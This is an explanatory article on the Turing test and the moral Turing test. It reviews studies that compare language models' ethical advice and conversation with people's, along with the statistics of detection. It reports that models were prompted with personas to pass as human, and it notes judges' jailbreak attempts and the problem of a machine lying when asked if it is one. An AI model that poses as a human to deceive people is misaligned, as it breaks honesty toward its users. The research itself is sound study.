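# Can a machine be told from a person in a blinded conversation about ethics, and what does the result show?

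## The imitation game and its version for ethics

In an imitation test, judges who cannot see the source try to tell a machine's words from a person's. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the best-known one, now usually called the Turing test, in 1950. Half a century later, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed what they called the moral Turing test, in which judge and partner talk only about moral questions. It was a thought experiment then, because no program could keep up such a conversation for long. Chatbots now do so easily, and researchers have begun to test the idea with real judges.

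### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge, whom he called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y, asks them questions, and then says which is the man and which is the woman. Everyone types, so the judge can't use tone of voice as a clue. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, he may reply that it is shingled and about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can write the same.

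Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. This first form of the game compares the machine with the man's success at passing for a woman. If judges are wrong in 40 of 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine that misleads them in 40 of 100 has done as well as the man. Later in the paper Turing restated the game with a man in the woman's place, and most researchers since have used a simpler reading in which a judge has to say which of two players is the machine and which is the person.

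Turing proposed the game because "Can machines think?" seemed to call for definitions of "machine" and "think". Taking those definitions from ordinary usage would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a closely related question in "relatively unambiguous words". People who will never agree about what thinking is can still agree on whether the judge named the right player. He wanted to know whether some imaginable digital computer would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

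Turing also liked the typed exchange because it separates a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, so a machine isn't penalised for lacking human skin. Questions and answers could also cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a chess move. The imagined respondent declines to write the sonnet, then takes about thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. None of the samples is about ethics, but the rules allow questions about it.

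Some of those rules cause more trouble, though, when the subject is ethics. Turing assumed that the machine does best by giving the answers a person would naturally give. It may therefore have to hide a strength in order to win, as it does with the slow, wrong sum. He also let the players boast as much as they liked about their charms, strength or heroism, while the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A judge who wonders whether the hidden partner is brave or honest therefore has only the partner's words to go on. That limit is sensible in a test of intellect, but it is a greater drawback in a test of ethics, where much of what people care about is conduct.

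In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits (some six thousand times the figure he gave for the machine then working at Manchester) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right half the time, so judges may still identify such a machine more often than not, and it needs to fool them in only three games out of ten. Five minutes of typing allows perhaps a dozen short questions, and the average judge is no specialist in spotting machines. Turing did not call the figure a pass mark, but others later used it as one. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa had passed, after 33% of the judges took it for human.

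### Two parties or three

The three parties in the game just described are a judge, a person and a machine. In the two-party form, the judge deals with only one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Turing used both forms. Two years before his 1950 paper, he described a restricted form of the test at the end of his report *Intelligent Machinery*, as the editorial introduction to the 1950 paper notes. A weak chess player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a program whose moves a human operator works out by hand, and has to guess which. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing described a jury that questions a computer, which has to convince a good proportion of them that it is a man.

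The two-party and three-party forms can give different results with the same machine. Suppose a judge holds a hundred two-party conversations, half of them with a machine. A judge who answers "person" every time gives the machine fifty successes, and one who answers "machine" every time gives it none, though neither has shown any ability to tell the two apart. In the three-party form, the judge has to pick exactly one of the two as the human, so a general leaning towards trust or suspicion cannot decide the outcome. She can also compare the machine's words directly with a person's before she decides. The natural score is the win rate, the share of contests in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and random guessing would put it at 50%. However, every session needs a live person as well as a live judge, and the judge has to divide a few minutes between two conversations.

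The machine in recent tests is nearly always a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A prompt is the text the model receives before it writes. It includes the judge's question and usually some standing instructions that the judge never sees. A persona prompt instructs the model to pretend to be a particular kind of person, such as a tired fifty-year-old nurse who types without capitals and has no patience with philosophy. Because the same model writes differently with different instructions, a test result applies to the combination of model and prompt. With a suitable prompt,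 language models now pass short tests of general conversation.

### The moral Turing test

Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, began by asking whether anyone could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. He took the question to Varner, an ethicist, and they wrote *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) with Zinser. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine that itself acts morally. Anyone building one needs a way to tell whether they have succeeded, but ethical theories disagree about what makes an act good. Kant held that a good act must come from duty and from reasoning on principle, while Bentham judged an act by how much happiness or suffering it produces. A machine could do well by one standard and badly by the other, and philosophers have no agreed procedure for choosing between them.

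Turing had faced a similar deadlock over "thinking", and the three philosophers adapted his solution. Stahl (2004) explains in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* that philosophers are unlikely to agree on what ethics and morality are, so they cannot directly answer whether computers can act morally, but an observer can still check whether a computer passes for a moral being. He adds that the direct question often depends on people's metaphysical convictions, which experiments will not change. The philosophers' proposal, which Stahl quotes, restricts the standard Turing test to conversations about morality. If human judges cannot identify the machine at better than chance accuracy, the machine "is, on this criterion, a moral agent".

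Allen, Varner and Zinser's test is harder than the one in Turing's forecast. The machine he predicted would fail it, because judges who are right 70% of the time are well above chance. They also drew a bolder conclusion. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a new one, whereas Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that a machine that passed would be a moral agent, if only "on this criterion".

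This approach avoids the disagreement in one respect, since a judge needs no moral theory to guess who wrote an answer. A Kantian and a utilitarian could disagree about every case in the conversation and still agree about which partner was the machine. But the test is neutral because the judge considers only resemblance to people, and people are an uneven moral standard. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, object that a machine that merely passes as human may be as fallible as humans are, and they want more from machines that people depend on.

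The rules also allow the judge to ask "Are you a machine?", a question Antipov (2025) raises in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*. The question has no moral content, but the reply is either truthful or a lie, and people judge lies morally. A machine that tells the truth loses immediately. This hardly matters in Turing's game, because the man is supposed to deceive the judge and nobody thinks worse of him for it. It is a real defect in a test meant to certify a moral agent, though an organiser can reduce it by forbidding the question.

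Allen, Varner and Zinser saw another weakness themselves, according to Antipov's account of their paper. A conversation mostly tests reasoning, which suits deontology, the family of theories (Kant's among them) that judges an act by duty and by the principle behind it. Other theories use different standards. A utilitarian would judge a carer by whether she gives the right medicine, however well or badly she can explain why it matters.

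So they proposed a test based on actions instead of conversation. The judge would read pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by an artificial agent, with every clue to the agent's identity removed, and would try to say which was the machine's. They dropped this version as soon as they had stated it, because a machine might stand out by acting consistently better than a person in the same situation. For example, judges would learn to recognize a machine that always returned excess change, so its honesty would make it fail the test.

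Their remedy was the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other instead of trying to identify the machine. The machine passes unless judges pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than they pick the human. The judge reads only descriptions of what the agents did, so the machine does not need to lie about what it is. Later researchers applied the idea to written answers, asking the judge which of two answers is morally better without revealing who or what wrote them. These versions go by the same name.

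The comparative version doesn't penalize a machine for being better than people, which is what Gerdes and Øhrstrøm wanted. They recommend it as a tool for risk assessment during design. But a judge who has to say which act is less moral must apply some moral standard, so this version brings back the disagreement that Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped to avoid with the first one. A utilitarian and a Kantian who read the same pair may well choose different acts as the less moral one.

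The pass rule is also weaker than it looks, because it only counts the pairs in which the machine does better. A machine would pass easily if it did slightly better than the human in 95 pairs out of 100 and something monstrous in the other five. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe the aim more strictly than the original rule does, as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" over a set of situations. Their wording is better for assessing risk, because an engineer needs to know about the five bad cases.

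Philosophers still argue over whether the 2000 proposal's name is apt and its conclusion justified. Bohn defended the proposal in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025. One disputed problem, which Antipov takes from Proudfoot, is the false positive, in which a machine may pass because its programmer was cunning or because the judge was gullible.

### Four questions in one test

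Much of the argument about these tests arises because people use a single verdict to answer several questions. Suppose a judge types that her mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is, though he died six years ago. The judge wants to know whether she should tell her mother each time that he is dead. One hidden partner writes, "I said he was at work. I'd say it again." The other sends a careful paragraph about honesty, distress and what the mother would once have wanted.

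In the original moral Turing test, the judge only has to identify the source. She may guess that the careful paragraph came from the machine, and over many such contests a researcher can count how often judges guess right.

The comparative version measures only which answer she prefers, and she could prefer either the one she attributes to a person or the one she attributes to a machine. She might think the careful paragraph gives better moral advice while feeling sure that a machine wrote it, or she might find the short reply more human but also more callous.

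Moral performance is giving morally acceptable answers, which a partner can do by repeating what people usually say about dementia and white lies. Moral competence is giving such answers because one recognises and weighs the considerations that bear on the case. One would expect a competent partner to change its advice if the mother were lucid and had asked for the truth, but not if only her name were different. A single reply cannot show this, however much the judge likes it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm acknowledge the distinction between being good and merely acting good, which they trace to Aristotle, but they answer that performance is all anyone has to go on, with humans as with machines. They have a point, and it is a reason to collect answers to altered versions of the case before drawing a conclusion about competence, since with a friend one has usually had years of such evidence.

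Wisdom also requires good judgement about how to live and act, including knowledge of one's own limits. A partner could weigh honesty against distress correctly and still fail to notice that it knows this family only from two lines of text, or that the exhausted daughter is really asking whether she may stop. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Beavers remarks that people call a phone smart without taking it to be thoughtful, insightful or wise, and he worries that computational accounts of thinking leave little use for those words.

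## What is hidden from the judge, and whom the machine is compared with

Blinding means hiding the source of an answer from the judge, so that she has only the words to go by. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) measured how much the source of ethical advice matters to people. They took dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times, and compared the columnist's replies with replies by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Participants who had not yet read any advice preferred a human expert 72.6% of the time. The figure was 53.2% among those who read both replies with the sources named, and 46.3% among those who read the same replies without the names. Naming the sources therefore raised preference for the human expert by about seven percentage points.

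### How much the judge knows

In the mildest form of blinding, the judge knows that one partner is a person and the other a machine, but not which is which. The live tests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* worked this way, with both conversations side by side on the judge's screen. The judge can't mark an answer down for coming from a machine unless she first guesses that it did. But if she is sure that one partner is a person, she can conclude by elimination that the other is the machine.

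Organisers can prevent this by also hiding how many of the partners are machines. A two-party test is the simplest way to do so, since the only partner may be a person or a machine. A test with several machines and several people, like the one in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), can also do so if the judges aren't told how many there are of each. Hiding the number is closer to ordinary life online, where nobody announces the proportion of machines. But a trusting or suspicious judge can then distort the score, as in any two-party test.

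The strictest form of blinding hides the fact that a machine is involved at all. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare pairs of short moral evaluations, one by a student and one by GPT-4, without mentioning a computer. When asked afterwards who had written the passages, only seven people (2.5%) suggested a machine, and 153 thought undergraduates had written them. This is the best condition for asking which answer is morally better, because judges who suspect nothing read for sense instead of hunting for clues. But judges can't be asked to pick out the machine without learning that there is one, and they can't then forget it. Aharoni and colleagues therefore collected the quality ratings first, then revealed the machine and showed the same pairs again for identification. As a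 result, these judges had already studied every passage closely before they tried to identify its source.

In a drug trial, ideally neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is getting the drug. Imitation tests rarely blind the machine in this way. Its prompt usually tells it to pass as a person, just as the man in Turing's party game knows he has to mislead the judge. Cameron Jones, who led the UC San Diego tests, calls the exercise "a game about lying for the models". A moral test run this way measures how the machine talks about right and wrong when told to pass as a person, and it may talk differently to someone who simply wants advice. Aharoni's team didn't instruct GPT-4 to imitate anyone, so their results are closer to ordinary use, but they don't measure how well the model would have passed with that instruction.

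### Clues that survive blinding

Even with the names removed, the speed and style of the replies can show the judge which participant is the machine. In a live chat, a program can return 150 well-written words in two seconds, which no typist can do, so organisers need to delay its replies. Bullet points, bold type, perfect spelling and stock phrases can also reveal a machine, though they have nothing to do with its moral views.

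Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured how much such clues reveal. People and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5 (released in 2025), answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each of 3,824 judges saw one human answer and one machine answer to the same question and had to say which was which. The researchers also scored the answers on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, and fitted a simple statistical model to those scores alone. The statistical model distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93%.

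GPT-4's answers were recognizable mainly because they were long and repetitive and had few typing errors. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer errors. Human judges kept treating length as a clue even though it no longer was one. When their task was to find the human answer, their sensitivity (a measure of how well they separated the sources, with guessing at zero) fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when it judged the same pairs, so the text still contained plenty of information about its source that most people missed. A result near chance with human judges therefore does not prove that the machine's answers are like a person's in every respect that matters.

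Researchers can edit the answers to make differences in style less noticeable. Aharoni's team asked GPT-4 to keep within 600 characters, corrected the grammar in both sets of answers, and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", with which GPT-4 began almost every answer. They did not match the lengths exactly, because they wanted to keep the model's natural way of answering. GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324, and 70% of the judges later named length as a difference they had noticed. Meincke's team tried to prevent differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies to imitate.

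Each of these fixes changes what the test measures, though removing bullet points changes it only slightly. A moral answer may be longer because it discusses someone the shorter one leaves out, and a length limit can remove that person's interests along with the padding. "In my opinion" may be a verbal habit, or it may show how much authority the speaker claims over someone else's decision, which is itself a moral matter. With style-matching, the judge reads GPT-4 writing like a particular columnist, which most users will never see.

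The same thing happened in Zhao's experiment, where the researchers kept only correct answers so that judges couldn't find the human by looking for mistakes. In the GPT-4 part, 295 of the 400 human answers were correct, as were 119 of GPT-4's 120. The filter removed a real difference in performance, so the result applies only to people who understood the story. That was reasonable for a study of style, but in a moral test the bad answers may be what the researcher wanted to know about. She could give some judges the raw answers and others the edited ones. If both groups do equally well, the edited features were probably not what gave the machine away.

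### Which people?

A finding that judges can't tell a machine from a person is incomplete without saying who the person was. In Aharoni's study, 68 students from an introductory philosophy course wrote answers, and raters chose the best one for each of ten cases, partly by how far they agreed with it. GPT-4's first answer was used without any selection. Comparing it with the best of the beginners' answers makes a higher quality rating for GPT-4 more impressive, but choosing only the best also removed careless and eccentric answers that might have helped judges recognise a human.

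Meincke's team used a much stronger human comparison, the columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. All twenty dilemmas had appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have learned his replies in training. In a first study, in 2023, readers who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's reply as the more useful in 57% of comparisons. The eleven ethics experts from a panel of academics and clergy who made such choices preferred it 55.5% of the time, but they made too few choices to distinguish this from an even split. Nobody had to say which reply came from the machine, though Meincke and colleagues cite earlier research in which people failed to distinguish ChatGPT's advice from that of several professional sources, including the same column.

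"Indistinguishable from an undergraduate" and "indistinguishable from an ethicist" are separate hypotheses, and a machine can pass a test of one while failing a test of the other. A program that wrote exactly like Appiah would be easy to tell from a nineteen-year-old student. "Indistinguishable from a wise person" is much harder to test, because the researcher has to find wise people first. A professional post doesn't identify them, and a vote among the judges would only show whom the judges admire. *Who are you?* (2026) compares a personalised model with the one individual it imitates. A pass there would show that the model resembles that individual, including their faults.

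How much the judge and the human have in common also matters. Students at UC San Diego were slightly better judges than the online participants, possibly because they could ask their hidden partners about campus life. A nurse trying to tell a machine from another nurse in a conversation about ethics could likewise ask about ward routines. She might identify the machine every time, but the result would not measure its ethics.

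### When the people use AI too

All of this assumes that the answers attributed to people were written by people. In many tests, these people are paid online participants whom the researchers never see and who can easily use a chatbot. If a participant pastes in a chatbot's answer, the judge is comparing one machine with another.

How often this happens depends heavily on where the researcher recruits. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey in the summer of 2025 on two platforms that pay people to take part in studies. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used AI, though they could not check any single answer with certainty. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence,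 because they matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to the workers' 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT.

A rough calculation shows how these rates of cheating would affect a test. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time against unaided people, but can only guess, and so are right 50% of the time, when the "human" answer also came from a chatbot. If 1% of the people cheat, accuracy drops to 79.7%. If 80% cheat, it drops to 56%, and judges can hardly tell people from a machine they could otherwise have identified easily. The distortion can be worse in a live three-party test, where a machine told to type casually may seem more human than someone pasting in polished paragraphs.

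The 1% figure is reassuring for Prolific studies in general, but perhaps less so for studies about morality. In more than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, workers had used AI for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or an evaluation. The researchers also observed only ChatGPT use, while three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. The threat of losing payment is no deterrent either, since workers were paid for all 60 submissions in which they had used AI against explicit instructions and the researcher had made a decision.

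Researchers who try to remove the cheats can cause the opposite error. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text online reported AI-written answers, and the sign they mentioned most often was an AI-like style. Anyone who discards answers for their style also discards honest people who write that way. The people who remain are then easier to tell from a machine than people in general are. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which is better because it checks how the text was entered rather than how it sounds. Seating the participants in a supervised room would be safer still, but the group would be smaller and less varied.

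### Reading answers and asking questions

Judges in the Aharoni, Meincke and Zhao studies read finished answers, so they all see the same material and can't use typing speed as a clue. They also can't follow up on an answer. In the case of the mother with dementia, a judge who could reply could add a fact, or object without adding one, and see which changes the advice.

Most research on moral advice from machines has left out the conversation that follows the first answer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) points out that earlier studies mainly used one-way advice, so they couldn't show how human and machine advisers respond once the user has shown what she wants to hear. An adviser who gives a sound first answer but drops it at the first objection would do well in a study where participants only read the advice.

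Live questioning is harder to standardise because each judge asks different questions. Some of its benefit is also lost once the conversation is over. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from live three-party games as fixed transcripts for programs to judge. The programs see only the replies to the original judge's questions and can't ask their own, even if that judge spent the five minutes on an uninformative topic such as the weather.

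Aharoni's team thought dialogue would probably give judges more chances to tell the machine from the person. It may, but it also gives the machine more chances to seem charming, and the evidence from live tests of general conversation is mixed.

### Two tests that the judges won

In two three-party tests published in 2025, judges almost always identified the machine. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games with ChatGPT-4, using different judges and human partners, and the judge was right in nine. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, and followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could. They set no time limit and had men imitate women in a separate game as a benchmark. All but one of the participants identified the machine, and the researchers concluded that recent claims that machines had passed the test were unsupported.

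Nine out of ten is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would do that well or better about once in a hundred tries. But ten games are too few to estimate the true rate of detection precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails, arguing that it rests on rigid criteria and limited data. He also defends two-party tests as valid alongside three-party ones.

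The models were certainly part of the reason. In the San Diego tests, GPT-4o, an older model included as a baseline, won only 21% of its contests, so judges were right 79% of the time with five minutes to decide. The newer GPT-4.5 won 36% without a persona prompt and 73% with one, so adding the prompt raised the score more than changing the model did. In an earlier two-party test, GPT-4 with a persona prompt had passed for human 54% of the time. The instructions and the format can evidently change the score a lot even when the model stays much the same, so the models alone don't explain the two 2025 results.

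Another possible reason is that Temtsin set no time limit, and a judge with an hour can try things that don't fit into five minutes. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the UC San Diego models also passed in fifteen-minute conversations.

Later results suggest that the 90% figure may not apply to current machines. In a Finnish test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. That is close to chance, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still have been two in three. To separate the effect of the test design from that of the model, researchers would have to test GPT-4 and a current model under both the Temtsin and the San Diego procedures, with the same prompts and the same pool of judges.

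## What it means to tell a machine from a person

Judges can tell a machine from a person if their verdicts depend on which of the two they are facing. They needn't be certain or able to give a reason. A judge who calls real people human 67% of the time and a machine human 54% of the time is often wrong about both, but she is responding to some difference between them. This ability comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it.

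### Accuracy and sensitivity

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. In a three-party test it is 100% minus the machine's win rate, so if a machine wins 36% of its contests, the judges were right in the other 64%. In a two-party test, accuracy also depends on how many of the partners were machines. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of counselling sessions, two-thirds of which had a language model as the therapist. They were right 56% of the time. Answering "machine" every time would have been right 67% of the time. The experts instead marked 51% of the human transcripts as machine-written, and 57% and 60% of those from the two models. At those rates, they would have scored about 58% if every therapist had been a machine and 49% if every therapist had been a person.

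Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", doesn't depend on the mix. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. The theory assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an overall impression of how human the partner seems. It also assumes that her impressions of people form one bell curve and her impressions of machines form another of the same width. The judge says "human" whenever her impression is above some cut-off. A trusting judge has a lower cut-off than a suspicious one, but changing the cut-off doesn't move the curves. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

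To calculate it for a two-party test, a researcher needs the hit rate (here, the share of people whom judges call human) and the false alarm rate (the share of machines that they call human):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If judges call the same proportion of people and machines human, d′ is zero, whether that proportion is 90% or 20%.

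Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a two-party test whose results show why this matters. They recruited 500 people on Prolific, each of whom played one five-minute game. Some served as the human comparison, and the rest each questioned a single partner, which was a person, GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that builds replies out of the user's own words with simple keyword rules. Judges called ELIZA human in 22% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, GPT-4 in 54% and real people in 67%. For GPT-4, therefore:

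d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) ≈ 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34

The same calculation gives about 1.2 for ELIZA. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.34 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 57% of the time if half her partners were machines. That is poor but better than guessing, and the difference between 67% and 54% was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

So the judges did separate GPT-4 from people, despite the paper's title. Jones and Bergen reached their conclusion by comparing 54% with 50%, the rate at which judges do no better than chance at identifying machines. But these judges leaned towards answering "human". They called people human 67% of the time, and would have done the same with a machine exactly like those people. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had considered this stricter standard and thought it might be unfair, because the machine has to deceive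 the judge while the person only has to be honest. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to rate the machine's skill, but it has no bearing on whether judges can tell the two apart, since a judge may use any difference she notices, including one that arises because the machine is lying.

*Who are you?* describes a much larger two-party test, to which the same caution applies. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a machine. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, even though they were wrong about the machines 40% of the time, which alone sounds close to guessing.

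Three-party tests need a different formula, because the judge compares two impressions and picks the partner who seems more human:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The factor of √2 arises because both impressions vary. The gap between them averages d′ but varies √2 times as much as a single impression, so z(proportion correct) equals d′ divided by √2. A judge with the same sensitivity should therefore do slightly better when she sees both partners side by side. With a d′ of 0.34, she would be right about 60% of the time instead of 57%, provided that splitting five minutes between two conversations doesn't reduce her sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues left out the factor, so their sensitivities of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5 become 0.78 and 0.19 on the scale used here.

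### The San Diego tests in full

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the San Diego tests in detail. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, to repeat the experiment on a different population, 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the judge's human partner. The judge could send each partner one message at a time, each up to 300 characters long. After at most five minutes, the judge said which partner was human, how sure she was and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

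Two of the models played with and without a persona prompt. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test: "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are ..." It also supplied recent news, the instructions given to the human players and details those players would know, such as the students' current courses. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, so the results show what a machine can do with a carefully selected prompt. ELIZA was included as a check on the judges. If they couldn't identify it as a machine, they weren't trying or the set-up wasn't sensitive enough to reveal a difference.

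The table lists the win rates and the sensitivities calculated from them using the forced-choice formula. LLaMA is an openly available model from Meta. The last three rows come from a later experiment with fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Games | Win rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 254 | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 247 | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 123 | 38% | 0.4 |
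| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 141 | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 125 | 21% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, persona prompt, 15 minutes | 150 | 59% | −0.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt, 15 minutes | 151 | 56% | −0.2 |
| ELIZA, 15 minutes | 95 | 17% | 1.4 |

The persona prompt, which told the model to be nineteen and bored, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than a chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass. They argue that every program needs some instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model and make the prompt unnecessary. Their argument holds for what the model can do, but not for how it writes without a persona prompt.

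They also infer that even strong models can't easily work out for themselves how to seem human, but this may already be out of date. For the Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context*, GPT-5.2 wrote its own role prompt from the same description of the game that the participants received. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Judges finished close to chance, although they had no time limit and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

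The fifteen-minute experiment addressed the concern that judges in San Diego had been rushed. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. They recruited 205 Prolific workers and didn't let anyone finish early. The typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5's win rate of 59% was only marginally above chance after a statistical correction. Judges were better at spotting ELIZA with the extra time, but LLaMA's win rate didn't change. The fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% could be due to the different model, the extra time or both.

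Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the partner was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing imagined they would, in only 12%. Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random keys, or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction meant to override the model's prompt, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps, Jones and Bergen suggest, because models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In their 2024 test, by contrast, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. Both findings are correlations, and may reflect which questions good judges prefer. Still, a judge limited to moral questions could not use random keys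 or jailbreaks, and would be left with questions about opinions and experiences.

Judges mostly based their decisions on how their partners talked. They cited linguistic style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%, and many could report only a gut feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they pointed to how a partner handled questions (one always asked a question back) or to something the partner didn't know. The judges' explanations also make ELIZA's 23% look less like inattention. Some chose it as the human because it was unhelpful or sarcastic, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges were relying on expectations about machines that didn't fit ELIZA.

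### Why a 73% win rate is not indistinguishability

If judges couldn't distinguish GPT-4.5 from people, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it in 185 of 254 games, far more than chance would explain. They noticed a real difference but mislabeled it, which is why d′ is negative. A judge who knew this could reverse her usual choice and be right 73% of the time without having become any more perceptive. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans", but "indistinguishable" describes LLaMA's score better than GPT-4.5's.

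Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. A judge comparing two real people might choose one more often because of her personality or writing style. They argue that a successful machine only has to seem more human than most people do. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person, which is what matters to somebody it deceives. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is indistinguishable from a person, though, because the two people in the example are distinguishable as well. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human players would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. This would be worth testing, because if the win rate dropped to 50% when both partners had the same instructions, the judges had probably been responding to the character rather than the machine.

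Language models make the same kind of mistake when they act as judges. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-4 read transcripts of earlier games. It judged 35% of the real people to be human, compared with 71% of the conversations with the most successful GPT-4 persona, a sensitivity of about −0.9. The study by Zhao and colleagues shows how this can happen. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers, whether it was asked to find the machine's or the person's. The longer answer was usually the machine's, so length was informative in both tasks, but GPT-4 wrongly treated it as a sign of the person in the second. Its sensitivity was 0.79 when looking for the machine's answer and −1.11 when looking for the person's (both without the √2 correction).

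The San Diego transcripts also contain differences that can help tell a machine from a person but that the human judges missed or misread. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, human judges were right in 40% of the games against machines with a persona prompt. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, was right in 89% of pairs overall and did about as well when the machine had a persona as when it didn't.

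A win rate of exactly 50% wouldn't show that a machine is indistinguishable from a person either, though Jones and Bergen write that it would in a three-party test. Suppose half the judges take slang as a sign of a person and the other half take it as a sign of a machine imitating one. If only the machine uses slang, the first half always mistake it for the person and the second half never do, so its win rate is 50%. A similar but smaller split occurred in San Diego, where LLaMA's 56% combines a win rate of 45% among undergraduates with one of 65% among Prolific workers.

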